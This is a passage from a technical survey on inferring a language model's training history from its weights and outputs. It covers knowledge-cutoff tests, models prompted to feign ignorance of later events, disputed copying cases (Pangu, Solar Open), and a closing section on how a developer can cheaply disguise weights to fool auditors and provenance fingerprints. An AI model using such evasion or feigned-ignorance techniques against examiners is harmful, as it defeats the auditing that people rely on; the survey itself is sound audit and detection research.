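| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
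| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | none | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |

Anthropic lists February 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. The test recovered the earlier date. Accuracy fell from 37.0% in January to 27.2% in February, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test found little trace of the last five months of data. This is probably common, because people write about an event for years, and a corpus contains only the earliest coverage of events from its last few months.

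GPT-5.6 Sol's measured cutoff is four months later than the one its developer states. This could mean that its training data included material from after the stated date, but a fitted curve can be off by a few months, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions includes lucky guesses. A correct answer giving one exact, unguessable fact from April 2026 would be better evidence of later training data than the curve.

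The date also varies by subject. Claude Haiku 5.5's knowledge of market movements ended in March 2026, of industries in June, and of economic policy in August. The test detected no decline in its knowledge of individual assets' price changes. It also detected no overall decline for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 between January 2023 and March 2026. Like Jia's small models, that model may have had too little knowledge for a drop to show.

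### Later facts from other sources

A right answer shows that the information reached the model, but not necessarily during pretraining. After pretraining, developers fine-tune models on newer examples, some of which other models wrote. A model trained to imitate a newer model's answers can learn facts more recent than its own pretraining data.

Researchers who train models only on old text have found that later information still gets in. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that scanned books carry modern traces, such as library stamps and catalogue numbers. They cite an earlier model with a 1930 cutoff that could still name the US president of 1936. They also argue that instruction data written by modern models brings in modern language and ideas, even after developers filter out explicit facts. In the instruction data for their own model, TypewriterLM,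 they therefore allowed only answers built from the words of pre-1913 documents.

If a service looks up answers on the web, the test dates the search index instead of the model. An examiner who has the weights can rule this out by running the model offline, but a customer of an online service has to trust the provider's settings.

Automatic graders also make mistakes. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that, asked when the boxer George Foreman died, replied that he was still alive as of 2025. He died in March of that year, but an automatic grader might accept the answer. One model they checked got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which they attribute to guesses and grading errors. A few answers marked correct after a drop in accuracy are therefore weak evidence that a model knows about later events, unless someone has read the answers.

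### Models that act as if they knew less

A developer could also instruct a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier. Most research on this comes from people who want to test forecasting on past events, which requires the model to ignore the outcomes.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three models to assume an earlier knowledge cutoff. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about later events, but only 19.2% of the time when the later event mattered indirectly. For example, a model that assumes a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, so if it answers 2021, it has used its knowledge of the pandemic. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded roughly 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 roughly 50%.

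Prompts work better when they have the model restate the cutoff and recall relevant dated facts before answering. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), this raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 39% to 59% on indirect questions, and from 72% to 90% on yes-or-no questions about whether a historical event had happened.

A model's forecasts can reveal knowledge that it doesn't state. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only information from before 2023. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The models did better on questions whose outcomes they had probably seen in training, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

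Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed this. The reasoning models had a larger gap than the other models, yet 98.8% of their written explanations contained no later information.

Harder questions don't explain the gap. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with a later cutoff, scored 0.136 (lower is better). The two did about equally well on questions about events after both cutoffs. An examiner could use the same comparison on a model whose answers deny knowledge of the events. If it forecast them much better than a model with a known earlier cutoff, that would suggest it had seen the outcomes.

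Other 2026 work also finds that language models have trouble feigning ignorance. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, and none was fully persuasive. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) points to evidence that models with better recall of later events also leak more of that knowledge. Training a model to forget facts is a stronger measure than instructing it to feign ignorance, but *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) finds that the forgotten facts are often easy to recover. The section "Which marks a deliberate evader can remove cheaply" covers what a determined developer would have to spend.

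### When pretraining stopped

Even a perfectly measured cutoff gives only a lower bound on the date when pretraining stopped. A run can't finish before its newest training text exists, but it can finish much later, because developers collect the data first and may reuse an old corpus.

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a measured knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and came out on 15 October 2025. Based on those dates alone, pretraining could have ended at any time between them. The February lower bound assumes that the model learned its newest facts in pretraining. If it learned them in fine-tuning, pretraining could have ended before February.

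A model's knowledge sets an earliest possible date for the end of its pretraining, but the true date can be much later. TypewriterLM's data ends in 1913, so its knowledge shows only that pretraining ended no earlier than that, though Luo and colleagues published the model in 2026.

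## Case reports: what outsiders inferred from three released models

Most of the experiments described so far used models whose training history the researchers already knew. Between July 2025 and January 2026, outsiders who lacked that knowledge published conclusions about three released language models. An analyst worked out some of what was and wasn't in the training data for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. One group argued that Huawei had built on a competitor's weights while claiming to have trained from scratch, and another group argued the same about the South Korean startup Upstage.

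### gpt-oss: the length of each token's vector

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the pretraining data only as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on STEM subjects, code and general knowledge and a cutoff of June 2024. In September 2025, an outside analyst looked for more detail about this data in the embedding table, which holds a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token.

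The analyst computed the length of every token's vector. About 936 tokens formed a separate group with lengths of around 2, while the longest vectors, for tokens such as "accordingly" and "code", had lengths of about 245. The short group consisted mostly of markers OpenAI had reserved and a few single bytes. Eleven of those bytes, F5 to FF in hexadecimal, never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, so the training data could hardly have contained them. The analyst therefore took a short vector as a sign that the token never appeared in training.

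The update rule supports this reading. A training step produces a gradient for a token's input vector only if the token appears in the batch. If a token never appears, only weight decay can change its vector. Training repeatedly updates the vectors of tokens that do appear, and those vectors grow.

A reader objected that the explanation assumes OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings, which developers often exempt, and that the model uses separate tables to read tokens and to predict them. With a shared table, every vector gets a gradient at every step, because training lowers the probability of all the tokens that didn't come next.

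The model card shows that the model has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, not a shared one. It lists 1.16 billion weights for the two together, which matches 201,088 tokens × 2,880 numbers per token × 2 tables. The card doesn't give the optimizer or weight decay used in pretraining, so that part of the objection stands.

This only slightly weakens the claim that the tokens never appeared, because unseen tokens would end up with short vectors with or without weight decay. Without it, an unseen token's vector would keep its starting length, which would be 2 if its entries started at about 0.037. With weight decay at ηλ = 0.00002, the entries could have started with a standard deviation of 1, PyTorch's default for embeddings, and the vectors would have shrunk from a length of about 54 to 2 after roughly 164,000 steps.

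The objection matters more for the analyst's proposal to estimate the starting scale from how much the lengths of the short vectors vary, and the number of training steps from their average length. This wouldn't work even if OpenAI did use weight decay. The lengths of random vectors with 2,880 entries vary by about 1.3% of their average, whatever the scale of the entries, and weight decay shrinks the average and the variation by the same factor. Both measurements therefore give only the starting scale multiplied by the total decay.

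### Unusually long vectors

The analyst also found that, among tokens outside the basic Latin character set, those with the longest vectors included Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Such phrases are in the vocabulary because the text that OpenAI used to build its tokenizer contained a lot of spam. Their presence there doesn't show that the training data contained them too, because developers can build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another.

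A long vector is some evidence that the token appeared in training, but a poor guide to how often. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. If a token appears in one step out of a hundred, that typical size is ten times smaller than if it appeared in every step, so each appearance moves the vector about ten times as far. Over a long run, the random movements of the rare token and the common one add up to about the same length. This could explain why rare phrases have long vectors, but not why some of these vectors are longer than those of ordinary words.

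Besides measuring length, the analyst tested tokens on GPT-5, whose weights are secret. All of OpenAI's models since GPT-4o use nearly the same vocabulary, so the analyst could use the gpt-oss weights to choose which tokens to try. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people". It had apparently learned roughly what the token meant but not how to spell it.

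The analyst then took the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked three GPT-5 models and both gpt-oss models to translate each one and name its language, four times per token. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, the largest GPT-5 model got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4, the control, answered all of them correctly, so the questions weren't too hard.

As with the questions about dated news, a correct answer is much stronger evidence that the token was in the training data than a wrong answer is that it wasn't. The test did not include Chinese tokens with vectors of ordinary length for comparison. If GPT-5 also failed on 19 of 49 of those, vector length would have added no information.

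The analyst concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites, but the phrases could have come from other sources, such as GitHub, a site for sharing code. Tokens with more search results on GitHub were more likely to be recognizable to the models, with a rank correlation of 0.448. Some of those results were spam, and others were lists of phrases that content moderators want to block. The correlation doesn't establish GitHub as the source, because a phrase that is popular elsewhere would also be common on GitHub.

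None of this contradicts the model card, in which OpenAI reports that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but doesn't claim to have removed spam. The analyst also suggested that words such as "code" have long vectors because reinforcement learning on coding problems came last. The card confirms that OpenAI used reinforcement learning on coding, maths and science problems after pretraining, but the vectors alone can't show that this made them long.

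### Pangu Pro MoE: the spread of attention weights

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025. Its feed-forward layers are split into many parts, called experts, and only a few process each token. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) introduces a way of grouping the experts so that the computers running them share the work more evenly.

Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) claim in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it turned an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and continued training it. The paper lists six authors, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* describes the analysis as anonymous.

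The test needs only the weights of the two models:

1. In every layer, compute the standard deviation of all the entries in the query matrix. Do the same for the key, value and output matrices.
2. For each type of matrix, list the results in layer order, which gives a curve across the depth of the model.
3. Subtract the curve's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that only its shape remains.
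4. Compute the Pearson correlation with the other model's curve, stretching the shorter curve if the models have different numbers of layers.

The Pearson correlation is 1 if two curves rise and fall in proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

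Yoon and colleagues also checked the test on models of known descent. Fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen models had almost the same curves as their base models. So did Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller Qwen model. This is the closest parallel to what Yoon and colleagues accused Huawei of doing.

### How often unrelated models match

The paper gives no false-alarm rate, meaning the share of unrelated pairs that would score as high as 0.927. Unrelated pairs could easily score that high, because two curves that both rise steadily with depth are highly correlated even if they differ in other ways. For example, if the standard deviations in five layers were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one model and 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 in another, the correlation would be 0.98, although the lists share only a rising trend.

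Twelve models make 66 pairs. Even if none of the other 65 scored as high as Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.5%. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same twelve models, many of which come from a single family.

HonestAGI partly conceded the point in its repository, *LLM-Fingerprint* (2025), acknowledging that some models overlap in their value and output matrices, the two types with the highest correlations between Pangu and Qwen. But the group argued that Pangu and Qwen had too many similarities for all of them to be coincidences. It said the two models also had similar curves for their normalization weights and for the bias terms of their query, key and value matrices. Qwen models up to version 2.5 have these biases, and most other open models don't.

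Several similarities are weaker evidence of copied weights if they have a common cause. A developer can copy an open model's design, including its bias terms, without copying any weights. The curves could also be alike if two teams used similar starting weights, learning rates and data.

Huawei denied the accusation. According to The Decoder, the company said it had developed the model itself and trained it from scratch on its own Ascend chips. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) quotes a 5 July statement in which Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab acknowledged using some code from other open-source language models and said it had followed the licences. A model can be trained from scratch with reused code, and the reuse could explain some of the similarities. Huawei did not support its denial with training logs or checkpoints in either account.

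### Later tests of the same statistic

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that HonestAGI's statistic correctly classified 99.6% of model pairs in LeaFBench, a benchmark for recognizing related models. At a threshold that misclassified 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 99.2% of related pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 99. But an outsider who compared a new model with 100 unrelated public models at that threshold would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false match. Zhang and Goldstein also point out that the benchmark contains no enlarged or pruned models, so it provides little evidence about upcycling.

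Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran the statistic on a more varied set of pairs and got worse results. They compared models from different developers, models of different sizes from the same series, and models with the same base. Pairs with the same base scored high, but the scores for the other two groups overlapped heavily, including around 0.92. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 isn't directly comparable with Pangu's 0.927. Still, the overlap means that two models that share no weights can get a fairly high score.

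Chen and colleagues propose a replacement called Trace, which correlates the overall size of each matrix across layers and separates the groups better. When a matrix's entries average about zero, its overall size is the standard deviation times a constant. Correlations ignore constant factors, so the two statistics should give almost the same results on the attention matrices. The main difference is that Trace also covers the feed-forward matrices, which probably explains most of the improvement.

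Yoon and colleagues also looked at the feed-forward matrices, and their results help HonestAGI's case a little. Pangu's curves were again very similar to those of Qwen2.5-14B, whereas the curves of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B were quite different from each other. But the two Qwen models were the only pair used for comparison, and they differ in generation as well as design.

Pangu's score of 0.927 is also low for a derived model. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuned models scored 0.999 or 1.000 against their bases. If Huawei did start from Qwen, much longer training could explain the gap, since Huawei reported training on 13 trillion tokens. Yoon and colleagues say the match with Qwen shows that their fingerprint can survive training on that scale, but this argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu came from Qwen. Without that assumption, nobody knows what score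 to expect after so much further training, and 0.927 might be typical or unusually high.

The dispute seems to be unresolved. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin". Tests that match individual directions in the two models' weights would provide stronger evidence. The section "Which marks a deliberate evader can remove cheaply" covers these tests and attempts to defeat them.

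### Solar Open 100B: comparing normalization weights

Upstage unveiled Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025. Upstage was one of five teams in a South Korean government competition to build national AI models, which had to be trained from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of another startup, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had copied and fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he based the claim on a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalization weights.

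These weights are the learned scales, one per channel, that a normalization layer applies to the hidden state. Both models have 4,096 channels, so each normalization layer has 4,096 weights. The weights start at 1 and usually stay positive during training. Ko compared the two models' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

Two lists of positive numbers always have a high cosine similarity if the numbers within each list are close together. For example, the weights (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0) in one model and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0) in another have a cosine similarity of 3.98/4.02 = 0.99, even though their deviations from the mean are exact opposites. Subtracting each list's mean gives (−0.1, 0, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of −1. Cosine similarity after subtracting the means is the Pearson correlation.

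The size of the effect is easy to work out. If two long vectors have nothing in common except that their entries have mean m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + (s/m)²)

This is 0.99 if the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, and 0.95 if it is 23% of the mean. A high value therefore shows mainly that each model's weights are close together. HonestAGI's test of Pangu avoided this mistake by subtracting the mean from each curve. A shared trend across layers may still be a weakness, because subtracting the mean doesn't remove it.

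### The corrected comparison

Sionic AI itself corrected the analysis in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which adds two models to the comparison. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, so it shows what a real derivative looks like. Phi-3.5-MoE is a Microsoft model with the same number of channels and no known connection with the others.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
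|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By Ko's measure, Solar Open was more similar to Microsoft's model than to the model he accused Upstage of copying. Any threshold low enough to flag Solar Open would also have flagged both unrelated pairs, so the similarity was no evidence of copying. The Pearson correlations of 0.01 and 0.02 are about what chance would produce, since the correlation between two random lists of 4,096 numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.016.

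Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM-4.5-Air, in case Upstage had shifted the layers. Copying should make matching layers stand out. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for pairs of layers in the same position and 0.940 for all other pairs, and the Pearson correlation was about 0.01 for both groups.

The perfect score for INTELLECT-3 could have been misleading if its developers had frozen the normalization weights during fine-tuning. Sionic AI checked and found that fine-tuning had changed these weights, but only by very small amounts. It had changed more than 90% of them in the first three layers and fewer than 10% from the fourteenth layer on.

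The correlation of 0.01 is therefore strong evidence against Ko's original claim that Upstage copied the model and fine-tuned it. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that Upstage started from GLM's weights and continued pretraining for a long time, because Sionic AI had no pair of models related in that way to compare. Sionic AI concluded that normalization weights alone aren't enough to determine whether one model derives from another.

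### The records Upstage showed

Upstage answered the accusation on 2 January with a public session at its office in Seoul. Digital Today reports that the chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed the model's training logs and checkpoints there. Kim said that the normalization weights of independent models naturally have high cosine similarity. He compared the accusation to pointing out that two English dictionaries have similar contents.

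He also made a weaker argument, that because the weights in question make up only about 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% must be completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because Ko's analysis hadn't found a difference in the rest. A match in a small share of the weights can still be strong evidence. If 4,096 independent numbers in one model had a correlation of 1.00 with those in another, the figure for INTELLECT-3, the case for copying would be very strong.

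Kim's comparison of the vocabularies was more relevant. Solar Open's tokenizer has 196,000 tokens and GLM's has about 150,000, and they share about 80,000, or 41% of Solar Open's. He said related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. This is evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but a developer can replace the tokenizer of a copied model, as HonestAGI suspected Huawei of doing.

Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that Ko then deleted his original analysis and argued instead that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without saying so. He also said that the two models' embeddings had almost the same distribution, but attributed this to their similar designs and code. Upstage replied that it couldn't have copied the training code, because the major open-model developers don't publish theirs.

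The designs are similar. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), dated three days after the session, states that the team kept its arrangement of experts close to those of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5, and describes a plan to pretrain on 20 trillion tokens in three months with 480 Nvidia B200 chips. A shared design makes some marks in the weights more alike, so a test for copying has to compare the suspect with independently trained models of similar design. Phi-3.5-MoE was a reasonable choice for this comparison, but it was only one model.

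The checkpoints are better evidence of training from scratch than anything in the final weights. An inspector with the early checkpoints could see whether the model started from random weights. If the inspector also had the training data, they could use the methods of Choi and colleagues to check that each checkpoint follows from the one before. A livestream can't replace this inspection, because viewers see only what the company chooses to show. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry planned another round of verification before the competition's first evaluation in mid-January.

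Ko apologized on 3 January, saying he had thought it right to alert the public quickly, before doing more checks internally and with others. The missing check would have taken little work, since one set of normalization weights across all of Solar Open's layers is only about 200,000 numbers, and other open models were available for comparison. *Dopamo's 4th Round* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports that Upstage was still one of the four companies in the competition in August 2026.

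## Which marks a deliberate evader can remove cheaply

A developer who expects an inspection can rewrite the numbers in the weight file before handing it over. This takes almost no computing and can change every norm, layer imbalance and sharpness value that an examiner might measure, without changing the network's behaviour. Marks in what the network computes are harder to remove, because the developer has to change that behaviour, which usually makes the network worse.

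### Marks that depend on how the weights are written

The size of the weights is the easiest mark to change. In the earlier AdamW example, a vector with a norm of 2.48 indicated that η/λ was 0.003. If a normalization layer cancels the vector's scale, the developer can double all its entries without affecting any output. The norm becomes 4.96, and the same formula gives an η/λ of 0.012. An examiner who knew that λ was 0.1 would infer a learning rate of 0.0012 when the real one was 0.0003. If the developer doubled every such vector, typical entry sizes would still match across layers, so comparing layers wouldn't expose the change.

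Rescaling also changes the imbalance between layers and the curvature of the loss. In the two-weight network with output uv and a target of 1, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output. At (1, 1) the imbalance u² − v² is 0 and the sharpness is 2, so the network could have trained at any constant learning rate up to 1. At (10, 0.1) the imbalance is 99.99 and the sharpness is 100.01, so the maximum is 0.02. A developer who trained at 0.5 could therefore rescale the weights to make it look as if the learning rate never exceeded 0.02.

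A developer can hide Adam's outlier channels by rotating the hidden state, because the outliers depend on the choice of axes. In the earlier example of 1,000 channels with one outlier, a random rotation spreads the large value over all the channels, and the kurtosis falls from about 825 to about 3. The outputs stay the same if the matrices that read and write the hidden state rotate with it. Most current models have a separate normalization scale for each channel, which a rotation would disturb, but the developer can fold those scales into the neighbouring matrices first. The large value still lies along some direction after the rotation, but it no longer lines up with a single channel, and that alignment was the evidence for Adam.

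The singular-value spectrum of a single matrix is harder to disguise, because reordering or rotating the rows and columns leaves it unchanged, but general rescaling does change it. An attention head's value and output matrices affect the result only through their product, so a developer can multiply one by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the model's outputs. This could give a value matrix trained with Muon the steeper spectrum typical of AdamW, though nobody seems to have tried it against a test for the optimizer. The spectrum of the product would stay the same, but the matched runs measured only single matrices, so it isn't known whether products also distinguish Muon from AdamW.

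Some marks are in weights the network hardly uses. The bias weights that helped identify the optimizer in small image networks fed into batch normalization, which cancels them. A developer could therefore set them to zero and adjust batch normalization's stored averages to match. A developer could also rescale the short vectors of tokens that never appeared in training to ordinary lengths without affecting any normal text.

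An examiner can undo part of this by putting every model into a standard form before measuring, for example by rescaling each pair of layers until they balance. Two copies of one model then look alike again, but the examiner can't recover the original imbalance because the developer has overwritten it.

### Fingerprints that survive rewriting

Comparing a suspect model's weights directly with those of a possible base model is just as fragile. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the weights of Llama 2 7B matched those of rewritten copies, on a scale where an exact copy scores 1. The score fell to 0.60 after rescaling and 0.39 after reordering. The paper's own method, GhostSpec, instead compares the models' singular values for two matrix products, query times key and value times output. It gave both copies 0.976, the same as an ordinary fine-tuned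 version.

GhostSpec also adds a little evidence to the dispute over Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei's model scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.06 with the earlier Qwen1.5-14B. But Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78 with Llama 2 13B, which comes from a different company, so two models can score fairly high without copied weights. Wang and colleagues call the Pangu result a potential connection that needs further evidence.

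*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) describes a fingerprint that two kinds of weight rewriting provably cannot change. One reorders the channels of the hidden state throughout the model. The other, linear mapping, multiplies the query matrix by an invertible matrix and the key matrix by the matching inverse. If a head had a single query weight of 6 and a single key weight of 2, linear mapping might change them to 18 and 2/3, but their product would still be 12. To compare two models, SELF takes the 256 largest singular values of one query–key product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of another in each of the first eight layers, then adds up the differences between the models.

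With Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B as the originals, derived models had distances below 21 and unrelated models had distances above 34, so a threshold of 24 separated the two groups. Rewritten versions of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, had a distance of 0.005 from the original after reordering and at most 0.026 after linear mapping. On a benchmark of 65 models, SELF identified 97.9% of related pairs at a threshold that misclassified 1% of unrelated pairs.

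These proofs don't cover every change that preserves the network's function. The normalization layer just before attention has one learned scale per channel, and a developer can change those scales and compensate in the matrices that follow. This changes both of SELF's products, but an examiner can remove the effect by multiplying the scales into the matrices before computing the fingerprint.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare directions as well as strengths. For each block of the network, they multiply the outgoing weights by the incoming weights. In the earlier two-neuron example, A contributes 4 × (1, −1) and B contributes 1 × (2, 1), for a total of (6, −3). After rescaling, A contributes 2 × (2, −2), so the total stays the same. Swapping the neurons doesn't change it either.

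Training pushes these products towards a multiple of the identity matrix in any network with skip connections, so unrelated models share that part. Thakur and Khoury subtract it and compare the rest. In their GPT-2 experiments, this cut the average similarity of unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The similarity score separated all 21 derived pairs from all 24 unrelated ones, and rewriting the weights left it unchanged. These models had only about 30 million parameters, but the method also correctly classified ten public models, three related to Llama 2 and seven unrelated. The method requires both models to have the same number of layers and channels, so it can't compare a model with an enlarged copy.

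*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares models by their neurons' activity instead of their weights. It runs both models on the same ten texts, finds groups of neurons that respond together, and reports the highest correlation between a group in one model and a group in the other. After reordering, three models scored at least 0.997 against their originals. After rescaling as well, the lowest score was 0.983.

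Models from the same developer can also score highly on this test. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 against Qwen2.5-3B, while a copy of Llama 2 with half its weights removed scored 0.50 against the original. A score around 0.5 therefore doesn't distinguish a damaged copy from another model by the same developer.

### Further training

Further training changes what the network computes, so it can alter marks that arithmetic can't. The table shows four models that other developers made from Llama 2 7B. The direct comparison and the SELF distance are measured from the base model, and the FNF score from its chat version.

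| Model | Further training | Direct comparison (unrelated models score about 0) | SELF distance (threshold 24) | FNF score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.013 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.011 | 12.7 | 0.92 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.010 | 12.7 | 0.83 |

Ordinary training was enough to make the direct comparison fail. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports similar drops for scores based on the weights, while its own score, based on how a model computes, stayed close to 1. SELF still matched Llemma to its base after further training on more than twice as many tokens as the whole Pythia pretraining run. The FNF score was lowest for the model with the least further training, so it doesn't measure how far a model has moved from its base.

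Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B specifically to change its SELF fingerprint. By the ninth step the model had lost much of its ability to predict text, but its distance from the original was still below 17. Wang and colleagues tried a similar attack on GhostSpec, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that it was hard to change the spectrum much without hurting performance, but they give no figures.

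These attacks may have been too crude to show what an evader can achieve. Qwen2.5-Coder, a capable model that Alibaba made from Qwen2.5-7B, has a SELF distance of 21.0, which is more than the attack on Llama 2 reached. A version of Llama 2 that other researchers had pruned to 1.3 billion parameters reached 23.3, just under the threshold. A patient attacker who used more data and smaller steps might cross the threshold and still have a usable model.

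*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured detection rates for a test that combines weights and behaviour. The test adds the difference between the parent's and the child's weights to the parent's starting weights, which gives a third network that represents what fine-tuning changed. It then checks whether the responses of the child and the third network together account for the parent's.

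| Change to the derived model | Derived models detected | Unrelated models flagged | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rounds of fine-tuning, image classifiers | 99–100% | 0–2% | None intended |
| Several rounds of fine-tuning, language models | 97% and 99% | 2% and 1% | None intended |
| Removing 10% of weights, then fine-tuning, image classifiers | 98–99% | 0–3% | Not given |
| Adding noise of 5–15% of the average weight | Little changed | Not given | Little or none |
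| Removing 50% or more of the weights | Much lower, especially for language models | Not given | Severe |

Adding noise or pruning lightly is easy but does little to hide a model's lineage. Heavy pruning hides it, but the model loses its usefulness. Shang and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give wrong answers to the questions used in the test. This worked best on language models, and the remedy is to use questions that the evader hasn't seen.

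SeedPrint, which detects a mark left by the starting weights, also still worked after further training. Li and colleagues trained a model further on children's stories and, separately, on computer code, and did the same with an impostor that had a different seed. SeedPrint identified the true descendant in both cases, whereas other fingerprints mostly reflected how similar the new data was to the old.

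### Copying behaviour into new weights

Distillation gets around every test for inherited weights. If an evader trains a freshly initialized network to imitate a stolen model, the new network inherits none of the model's weights, and the two correctly come out as unrelated on Thakur and Khoury's score. Distillation requires another training run, and the copy may be worse.

Shang and colleagues tried this with an image classifier that was 89.9% accurate. They distilled a fine-tuned version of it into a much smaller network without using the original data. To test the small network, they distilled it back into the original design and compared the result with the original.

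| Accuracy of the distilled copy | Copies detected |
|---|---|
| 65.4% | 76% |
| 50.3% | 54% |
| 48.6% | 36% |

Better copies were easier to detect, presumably because they had inherited more. But even the best copy had lost 24 points of accuracy, and a quarter of copies like it went undetected. The researchers give no false-alarm rate for this test. The rate may differ from the usual one because the second distillation starts from the original model's starting weights, which could make an unrelated network resemble the original.

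The word "distilled" can mislead, because DeepSeek made several of its distilled R1 models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. SELF measures distances of 3.4 to 4.8 between these distilled models and the models they started from. Their weights show their descent from Qwen and Llama, and R1's influence shows only in their behaviour.

### What the model knows and remembers

Marks in the outputs survive any change that leaves the network's function the same, so an evader has to train the model further to hide them. Training it as a chatbot suppresses recitation of its training text, which may be enough to get past an examiner who can only send queries, but an examiner with the weights can undo the suppression with more fine-tuning. Removing the memorized text would take unlearning, which is often reversible, or retraining without that text.

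A knowledge cutoff is also hard to hide completely. Telling a model to ignore later events works poorly on indirect questions, so a developer would have to erase everything the model learned from the later period, including facts it uses without stating them.

The trace left by the order of the training data is also hard to erase, because it is spread thinly over the whole corpus. It survived most fine-tuning, and the models that most clearly evaded the test had become far worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer might even out the difference with less damage by training again on a selection of early documents, but no one seems to have published an experiment that tests this.

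Models trained on the same data also resemble each other, even when they share no weights. *TokenPrint* compares the tokens that models rank highest after 250 prompts and subtracts the overlap that would occur whatever the prompt. Models trained on the Pile by different organizations scored 0.35 to 0.43 with Pythia, even when their tokenizers or architectures differed, while pairs with no known connection scored 0.15. Chat training removed little of the resemblance. Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version had a raw overlap of 0.81, against an average of 0.22 for unconnected pairs. Nobody has shown a way to remove this mark other than training on different data.

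### The marks by cost of removal

| Mark | What it reveals | Cheapest known class of change | Rough cost | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
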